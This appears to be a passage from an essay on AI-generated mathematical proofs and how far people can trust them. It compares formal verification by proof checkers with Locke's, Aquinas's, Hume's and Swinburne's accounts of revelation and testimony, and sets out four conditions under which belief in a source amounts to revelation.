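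Shorter code can still be unreadable, but explanations of the proof have begun to appear. Rubinstein has set out the central argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz. The argument constructs mathematical objects that must be divisible by very large numbers, which conflicts with a limit on their size. Simpler proofs use the same kind of conflict. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 in size can only be zero. Two longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, are attempts to rebuild the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language. AI systems did much of the writing, and nobody has independently reviewed either account in full.

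The most encouraging example so far is OpenAI's 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise its argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Such a summary is enough only for specialists who can supply the details, but mathematicians normally explain ideas to each other this way. Radziwiłł had called the original papers horribly written, so the writing may have caused much of the difficulty.

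The four-colour theorem is a less encouraging precedent. In 1997 Robin Thomas and three colleagues replaced Appel and Haken's proof with one that needed only 633 arrangements. A year later, Thomas still wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that nobody fully understood the result. Six mathematicians and computer scientists posted the newest proof in March 2026, after nearly a decade of work. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026), it uses 8,202 arrangements, more than five times as many as Appel and Haken's. Carsten Thomassen, one of the six, would still like a proof that doesn't need a computer.

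Those fifty years of work were still useful. The 1997 proof gave a method for colouring a map of n regions in about n² steps, and the new proof's method takes about n log n. For a million regions, this reduces a trillion steps to roughly 20 million, ignoring constant factors. The team also found structure in parts of maps that earlier proofs had avoided, and is now using it to study maps on other surfaces, such as a doughnut. People can therefore learn a lot by reworking a proof, even if they never find the simple explanation they wanted.

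People probably have a better chance of understanding the Riemann proof than the proof of the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken's computer went through a long list of cases, and there may be no simple reason why all of them work. Alpöge's code seems to use ideas that mathematicians already have. Superinteressante quotes Tao's impression that it draws on the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a web of conjectured links between distant parts of mathematics. For this reason, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, according to Vedomosti. A specialist in one of these areas can start with the part of the proof that uses her field.

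But a readable proof may lack what its author would normally have learned while working on it, which Tao calls the proof's "penumbra". A mathematician who spends years on a problem learns which approaches fail and why, and which steps are important. She includes some of this in her paper, and colleagues can ask her about the rest. Machines may eventually help here too. François Charton, who works on AI for mathematics, told Physics World that translating Lean proofs back into sketches and lemmas could preserve and extend mathematical knowledge.

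### Research as interpretation

Ted Chiang's one-page story "Catching Crumbs from the Table", published in *Nature* in June 2000, is set in a future without original human research. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal. Genetically enhanced "metahumans" have moved so far ahead that no human has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years. They share their findings directly between their minds, and ordinary journals receive only rough translations. Human scientists now interpret metahuman work by studying the translated papers, taking apart metahuman devices to see how they work, or observing metahuman research sites from a distance. The editorial defends this work as worthwhile and reminds readers that ordinary humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

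*Superinteressante* reports that Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks a model for the new ideas and overall plan of an AI-written paper, then tries to fill in the details himself instead of reading the paper directly. Jon Keating of Oxford wondered in the *Guardian* whether mathematics will come to resemble particle physics, where hundreds of researchers work together to make sense of results.

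OpenAI has organised some of this interpretation itself. In late October 2026 it claimed a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is a widely held assumption that certain problems have no fast solution. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that hundreds of papers rely on it. Many show that if the hypothesis holds, some other problem has no fast solution either. If the proof is correct, those theorems would remain true but would no longer rule out fast solutions, and people would want to learn from the proof where faster methods might exist. OpenAI asked a group of experts, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to examine and explain the result. The experts will receive the academic credit for what they write, and OpenAI says it will seek none for its models.

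The economist Filipe Campante gives a reason to expect more work of this kind. He and three colleagues asked readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. Afterwards, the readers trusted all news less, including their own paper, but compared with another group they visited its website more and were more likely to keep their subscriptions. Campante argues that when people find it harder to judge claims, they value anyone who can help them do it. Mathematicians who can interpret AI proofs might benefit in the same way. The analogy is loose, because readers will pay for news they need every day, but few people outside mathematics would need to understand a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

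In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao divided mathematical work into five stages: producing a proof, checking it, explaining it, digesting it as a community, and building it into theory and teaching. According to Superinteressante, he thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't handle the others alone, which leaves a role for interpreters. In Chiang's story humans never catch up at any stage, because the metahumans' minds are beyond theirs. Nothing so far shows that the proofs from 2026 are beyond human understanding. Radziwiłł's half page and the Jacobian counterexample suggest that some of these proofs contain ideas people can grasp once somebody has found them in the text.

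Chiang's interpreters also have an advantage over today's mathematicians, because the metahumans understand their own discoveries and could in principle explain them. It is unclear whether anyone or anything understood the Riemann proof when Claude finished it. Rubinstein and his colleagues may be working out an explanation for the first time, in which case their work is closer to original research than to translation.

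Both forecasts depend on a supply of people with enough training. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, fears that fewer people will spend years developing deep expertise once machines can solve the problems they trained on. He wrote on his blog that the literature could then grow enormously within a decade or two while no human community really understood it, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Radziwiłł could reduce 49 pages to half a page because he had spent his career proving theorems of this kind.

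## What makes believing a source a case of revelation, and do machine results fit?

The human scientists in Chiang's story spend their careers interpreting texts from minds far more capable than their own. Theologians have done similar work for centuries, and they and their critics have argued about when a person has good reason to believe a source whose reasoning she can't follow. Even defenders of revelation have usually wanted some evidence that a message comes from God.

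### A theorem from heaven

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke distinguishes two kinds of revelation. In original revelation, God puts a truth directly into someone's mind. In traditional revelation, which most believers depend on, that person passes that truth on to others in speech or writing.

Locke says God could reveal any proposition in Euclid, such as that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles. A woman who knew this only from an old tradition could reasonably believe it, but she would be less certain than someone who had compared the angles herself, because she could doubt whether the tradition began with God. Similarly, a reader of the Bible is less sure of the flood than Noah was. The reader can see the words but did not see Moses write them.

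Locke's point puts a limit on how much a revelation can support a belief. Even if God is never wrong, the reader has to judge whether the message came from God and whether she understands it correctly. If she is 95 percent sure that it came from God and 90 percent sure that she would then understand it, the revelation alone supports the belief to only

0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5 percent

A user of a proof-checking program has to make similar judgments about the program's verdict and the formal statement.

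Locke lets revelation overrule a merely probable opinion, and he thinks people can learn some truths only through revelation, such as that the dead will rise. But he rejects a supposed revelation that contradicts something a person plainly sees to be true, because she could never be as sure that God had said it as she already is that it is false.

*Locke on Enthusiasm*, by Boespflug and Pasnau, discusses a chapter that Locke added to the 1700 edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. The chapter attacks "enthusiasts", people who feel so sure of a message that they see no need to ask where it came from. They believe it because it is a revelation, and they take it for a revelation because they firmly believe it. Locke points out that zealots on opposite sides feel equally sure, so the feeling can't be evidence. The biblical prophets wanted outward signs as well. Moses heard a voice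 from a burning bush, but he did not go to Pharaoh until God had turned his rod into a serpent, a sign he could repeat in front of other people. For Locke, then, a well-founded revelation is supported by evidence about the messenger.

Locke's preference for working things out oneself suits a proof about a triangle better than a proof of 17 million lines. Earlier in Book IV, he admits that memory often fails people in long demonstrations, so they sometimes take a falsehood as proved. Someone who spent years reading the Riemann code would have good reason to trust several kernels more than her own judgment.

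### Aquinas on teachers and opponents

Thomas Aquinas, writing four centuries before Locke, worried less about relying on others. In the *Summa Theologiae* article *Whether sacred doctrine is a matter of argument?*, he calls an appeal to authority the weakest kind of argument when the authority is human and the strongest when the authority is God. He still cites philosophers and Church teachers, but only to make a conclusion probable.

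Thomistica's *Aquinas on the epistemology of authority* (2011) quotes a passage in which Aquinas gives human experts more credit. He says that a person who knows little is more certain of what he hears from a great expert than of what his own reason seems to show him. Aquinas also thinks a pupil has to start by believing her teacher, because she can't yet follow the principles behind the lessons. The teacher already understands them, and the pupil will too if she makes progress.

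In a disputation translated in *Aquinas on the use of reason vs. authority* (McPike, 2019), Aquinas says that the right kind of argument depends on its purpose. To settle whether something is true, a debater should cite authorities that his opponent accepts, such as the Old Testament in a debate with Jews. If the opponent accepts no authority, the debater has to use natural reason. But a teacher should always give reasons. If he cites only authorities, his students will be sure of the conclusion but gain no knowledge or understanding.

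Readers of the Riemann certification are in much the same position as those students, except that no teacher yet knows all the reasons. But in a debate about whether the theorem is true, a kernel can serve the purpose Aquinas gave to natural reason, because a sceptic who trusts neither Anthropic nor the Lean community can write her own kernel and run it on the exported proof.

### Hume's witnesses

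Christian writers often pointed to miracles as evidence that a message came from God. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that testimony could establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

The rule is easiest to see with odds. Suppose a company announces that its model has proved a famous conjecture. Say, for illustration, that the chance of its having a correct proof was 1 in 1,000, that it would announce a correct proof 90 percent of the time, and that without one it would announce a mistaken proof 5 percent of the time. The announcement multiplies the odds of a correct proof by 0.9/0.05, or 18, which brings them to about 55 to 1 against. A follower of Hume would not believe the claim yet. If a proof-checking kernel that accepts only one false proof in a million then accepts this one, the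 odds become about 18,000 to 1 in favour.

Hume also says that there should be enough witnesses, and that they should be sensible, educated and honest, with reputations to lose. The event should be so public that a fraud would certainly come out. His contrasting example is the ancient prophet Alexander, who started out in Paphlagonia, where few people were educated enough to expose him. Hume thinks educated people usually ignore a new religion at first, and that by the time they want to investigate, the witnesses and records have gone.

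Hume distrusts reports that benefit the person making them, and he notes that people enjoy being amazed. Both warnings apply to announcements about AI. Soon after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, a researcher at its competitor Anthropic called the release "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Nobody could have read most of the manuscripts by then, though Hume might have given the praise some weight because a competitor has no interest in exaggerating OpenAI's success.

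Following Hume's rule can also lead people to reject a truth. Hume describes an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost because he had never seen water freeze. Hume says the prince reasoned correctly, though he was wrong, and would need very strong testimony to be convinced.

In 1837 Charles Babbage, who designed early mechanical computers, argued that enough witnesses could establish even a miracle. He put the odds against a dead man's return to life at 200 billion to one and imagined witnesses who are wrong once in a hundred times. If their errors are independent, the chance that six are all wrong is one in a trillion, a fifth of the miracle's probability. Hume's defenders can reply that witnesses to a miracle have usually talked to each other or share the same hopes. Proof-checking kernels that different people wrote separately come closer to Babbage's assumption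 of independence.

### Swinburne's tests

The philosopher Richard Swinburne defends tests for revelation in his book *Revelation: From Metaphor to Analogy*, first published in 1992. Naghavi (2023), in *Analysis and Investigation of Richard Swinburne's Perspective on ‘Propositional Revelation’*, summarises three of his requirements: a genuine revelation must contain truths about important religious matters, come with a miracle, and set up an institution, such as the Church, to interpret it. According to Wartick (2010), Swinburne also asks whether God would be likely to express himself in this way.

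According to Apologetics315's *Book Review* (2013), Swinburne thinks people need less evidence for a particular revelation if they already have reason to believe in a perfectly good God, who would probably want to tell them something. Suppose a reported sign multiplies the odds that a message is genuine by 100. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 ends at 1 to 10 and should still doubt the message, while someone who starts at 1 to 10 ends at 10 to 1 and should believe it. Much of the disagreement with Hume is therefore about the starting odds. Hume argues that God's power does not make a miracle any more likely, because people can learn what God does only from the ordinary course of nature.

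*Lessons Learned from Swinburne* objects that the tests favour Christianity, because the idea that God would send prophets, work miracles and become a saviour comes from the Christian tradition. This is a serious objection to using the tests to compare religions, because a test is weak if its designers already knew which candidate they wanted to pass. AI companies that choose the tests for their own claims, as OpenAI at first did for Yang–Mills, are also tempted to choose tests that those claims will pass.

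Tests of this kind are much older than Swinburne. The Book of Deuteronomy tells people to disregard a prophet whose predictions fail, which is a test of track record. It also tells them to reject a prophet whose signs come true if he then asks them to worship other gods, so a good record does not guarantee that his next message can be trusted.

A believer can therefore have evidence for a revelation, much as a patient can have evidence that her doctor is competent. The belief rests on revelation because all this evidence is about the source. Without the source's word, the believer would have no reason to accept the particular claim.

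### "Simon says"

In Tymoczko's story, Simon is a brilliant Martian mathematician who at first publishes ordinary proofs. Later he starts to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it himself, at first only for technical lemmas, then for more abstract ones, and finally for whole theorems. Other Martians can often find proofs of his results. When they can't, they accept the results anyway on the grounds that "Simon says", because they admire him so much.

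Tymoczko thinks that the Martians are no longer doing mathematics at this point. To make this clearer, he imagines that Simon is also a religious mystic, who teaches that a morally good Martian can always see the right answer if it asks the question properly. A Martian who failed to see Simon's answer might then blame itself, and no failure would count against Simon. In another version, mathematicians start writing "Simon says" about results that Simon never mentioned.

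The story of Simon and the Martians was about Appel and Haken's computer. Tymoczko argued that "by computer" works like "Simon says", because both phrases refer the reader to an authority instead of giving an argument. He still accepted the computer's result, because people have strong evidence that computers are reliable, while the Martians have no such evidence about Simon. He therefore concluded that people know the four-colour theorem partly from experience.

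He is a little unfair to the Martians. If they have often found proofs of Simon's results, they have some evidence that he is reliable, though the results they can prove may be the easier ones. The more important difference is that anyone with Appel and Haken's method could write a new program and run it on another machine, whereas nobody else can repeat Simon's private verification.

The Riemann proof could easily have been a case of believing a result because "Claude says" so. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as admitting that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. If he had published only his four-page note, other people would have had to take his word for the theorem, and he would have had to take Claude's for much of the proof. He also released the code, so nobody had to rely on his word or Claude's.

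Tymoczko's last variation has come closer to happening. "Checked in Lean" is becoming a reason to accept results, but some of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with Lean code that did not state their main theorem. A reader who accepted such a theorem because of the code would be relying on a check that Lean never ran.

### Kissinger and unexplained authority

Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, was the best-known person to compare AI with premodern authority. In "How the Enlightenment Ends", published in *The Atlantic* in 2018, he described his alarm at a talk about a Go-playing program. He wrote that the printing press had helped reason replace religion as the main guide to knowledge, and feared that people would now come to depend on machines whose conclusions nobody could explain.

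In 2023 Kissinger went further in a *Wall Street Journal* essay with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They suggested that a seemingly all-knowing instrument that nobody understood might revive mystical religion. *Genesis*, Kissinger's book with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, appeared in 2024, after his death. It asks whether AI could lead people back to a premodern acceptance of unexplained authority.

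One reply is that premodern thinkers were less submissive than this suggests. Aquinas wanted teachers to give reasons, and Deuteronomy told ordinary people to judge prophets by results. Kissinger could answer that most medieval villagers never read Aquinas and did what their priest told them.

A stronger reply is that people can check an answer that nobody can explain. When the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it made a move that astonished professional players, who could not at first see the reason for it. But everyone who knew the rules could see who won. A certified proof is similar, because the kernels' result does not depend on whether Claude can explain itself.

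Kissinger and his co-authors are more convincing about foreign policy decisions, which he spent his career on. If a machine advises a president to give up a military base to prevent a war, nobody can find out what would have happened otherwise. They are also right that being able to check a machine's advice protects people only if somebody does check it. Citizens who always accepted the advice without looking at the available evidence would be treating the machine as an oracle, even if the evidence was good.

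### Four conditions

These arguments suggest four conditions under which believing a source amounts to accepting a revelation:

1. The only ground for believing the claim is who made it.
2. No person or device could check the claim.
3. An error would leave no trace that others could find.
4. The source alone decides what to disclose, and nobody can question it.

Locke's definition supplies one condition, that the believer has no reason for the belief except trust in the source. Someone with another reason, such as an argument or a measurement, could lose faith in the source and keep the belief, but this believer would lose both. The condition is not enough for revelation, because it also covers someone who asks a stranger the time and has only his word for it, even though she could look at a clock.

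That is why it matters whether anyone could check. Locke thought revelation was useful mainly for truths that people could not find by their own reason. If a check is possible, a source that lies or makes mistakes risks being caught, even if this particular believer never checks.

An error can also come to light without a direct check. Nobody can verify today that a bridge will stand for a century, but if it collapses before then, everyone will know. If officials burn the ballots after counting them, however, a mistake that a recount could once have caught may now be impossible to find. Hume had this kind of loss in mind when he wrote about records that had disappeared. If no such evidence survives, a source can be wrong for centuries and still be trusted.

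Control over disclosure matters because a source that chooses what people see can hide its failures. Failures are harder to hide when people can question the source, because their questions may expose a mistake. Gideon asked for a sign before he believed that God had sent him, and a referee can ask an author to justify a step.

The four conditions describe an extreme case, and many religious claims meet them only in part. Moses's audience could see his rod turn into a serpent, for example, and Swinburne expects people to judge whether a revelation's content is plausible. Machine results can also meet the conditions in part.

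### Five cases

The table applies the conditions to an ordinary person outside the group that produced the result.

| Case | Only ground is who said it | Nobody could check | Errors leave no trace | Source controls disclosure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof she has read | no | no | no | no | her own reasoning |
| The certified Riemann Hypothesis | no | no | no | no | checked by devices; often known through testimony |
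| Yang–Mills, 26 October to 10 November | nearly | no | yes, until release | yes, with the committee | close to revelation for outsiders, for two weeks |
| A machine-written manuscript with no formal proof | yes, until someone follows it | no | no | partly | an unchecked claim |
| A forecast for decades ahead | yes, if it comes without reasons | yes, for now | no, but they appear late | depends on the forecaster | close to revelation if it comes without reasons |

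Someone who has followed a proof does not need to trust its author. She may have made a mistake, but she or anyone else can go back over the steps. This is true whether a person or a machine wrote the proof. If Claude had produced a half-page proof that she could follow, she would know the theorem just as she knows one of Euclid's.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis also fails all four conditions, even though nobody has read the whole proof. The certifying statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints in full, gives the grounds for each conclusion and points to an overview of the checks. A newspaper reader who accepts the theorem relies on testimony, but the testimony is about tests that strangers can repeat. If every kernel missed a false step in the code, a better checker could still find it. Nobody can get a full explanation of the proof from Alpöge or Claude, which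 leaves people without understanding, as Aquinas warned, but they do not have to depend on either one's word.

In the two weeks between OpenAI's announcement of its Yang–Mills claim and the committee's report, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's word and its record with earlier proofs. They had not seen the argument or the code, and could not confirm OpenAI's statement that a Lean formalisation existed. The presence of five respected physicists was a reason to take the claim seriously, but the physicists had not yet endorsed it. An error could have gone undetected for as long as the files were unpublished.

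Locke says that reason must judge what a revelation's words mean as well as where it came from, but outsiders could not be sure what OpenAI was claiming. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, Woit complained that the press release did not explain what "existence" meant, and he wondered at first whether the result covered only a small volume of space. Many mathematicians who met at the Royal Society on 29 October criticised such secrecy, and according to Hindustan Times, they feared it could create an illusion of progress.

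Even so, the claim never met all the conditions for revelation. The five physicists could read the files, question OpenAI and run Lean, so they were checking the result while everyone else waited for a verdict. The committee's task was to examine the evidence, whereas a believer in a traditional revelation has no date on which she expects to see it. The secrecy still mattered, because in the meantime no outsider could test OpenAI's larger claim about the Standard Model.

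Readers can inspect a machine-written manuscript from the start, so it is less like revelation than its source might suggest. But until a reader or someone she trusts has examined the argument, she has little reason to believe the theorem except the model's reputation. Readers also still depend on the source for some information, such as how many problems the model tried and failed to solve. An unexamined theorem is best treated as a conjecture with some evidence in its favour, and the strength of that evidence depends on the track record of similar manuscripts.

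Whether a machine result fits depends most on details in the case of the forecast. Suppose an AI system says that a site for storing nuclear waste will not leak for eighty years. If the company that runs the system publishes a model of the rock and groundwater, geologists can test many of the assumptions now, and the forecast is an ordinary scientific claim with a large uncertainty. If the company publishes only the forecast, the residents have to rely on who made it, and many of them will die before anyone finds out whether it was right.

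A good record with short forecasts would be of limited help to them, because a system that accurately predicts next year's groundwater may be unable to predict how a steel container corrodes over several decades. Hume says that only a prophecy beyond human powers could be evidence of a revelation, and even then people have to wait to see it fulfilled. Similarly, the eighty-year forecast can't be evidence of the system's reliability until its outcome is known.

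None of the five cases meets all four conditions, but a machine could produce a claim that does. Suppose an AI system that nobody can question labels a certain statement about whole numbers as true, without giving an argument. Every proof of the statement in any system that mathematicians accept is too long to write down, and no calculation that people could ever carry out would reveal a mistake. The AI system's other results might give people good reasons to trust it, just as the serpent did for Moses's followers. They would still be accepting a revelation in Locke's sense, except that the proposer would be a machine instead of God.

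### How a case changes

The verdicts change as checking proceeds. When the committee published the Lean code for Yang–Mills, outsiders became able to test the formal theorem, as they already could with the Riemann Hypothesis. The written proof stayed secret for another two weeks, and Mint noted after the committee's report that nobody had yet given a reason. Readers can now examine that proof too. Checking of the larger claims about the Standard Model has progressed less. Outsiders can now see the files, but Woit, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, calls the committee's assessments of this material "highly incomplete".

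The status of a manuscript with no formal proof can change in several ways. Specialists may read it and follow the argument, as Radziwiłł did with the proof of the quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. An AI system may formalise it, and people can then rely on the proof checker's kernel, provided that the formal statement matches the theorem. Or somebody may find an error, such as a wrong sign, and the claimed proof fails.

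The Riemann proof is slowly moving towards the first row of the table. If Rubinstein's guide or a later account becomes complete and readable, some specialists will know the theorem by following the argument, while everyone else will still rely on the kernels or the specialists. The same theorem can therefore belong in different rows for different people.

A forecast becomes more like an ordinary claim when people also ask for predictions they can check sooner. If the waste-storage system predicts how much a test container will corrode in two years, geologists will learn something about its reasoning long before the eighty years are up. They learn most from a prediction that is unlikely according to other models. They would still have to extrapolate a long way from a correct prediction, but a wrong one would be a good reason to choose another site.

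A machine result can also become more like revelation over time. Suppose that in two hundred years nobody can run today's kernels, the last copy of the Riemann code is unreadable, and nobody ever wrote an explanation of the proof that people could follow. Mathematicians would still have reports from 2026 that several programs had accepted the proof. They would be like Locke's reader, who can see what the old book says but did not see its author write it.
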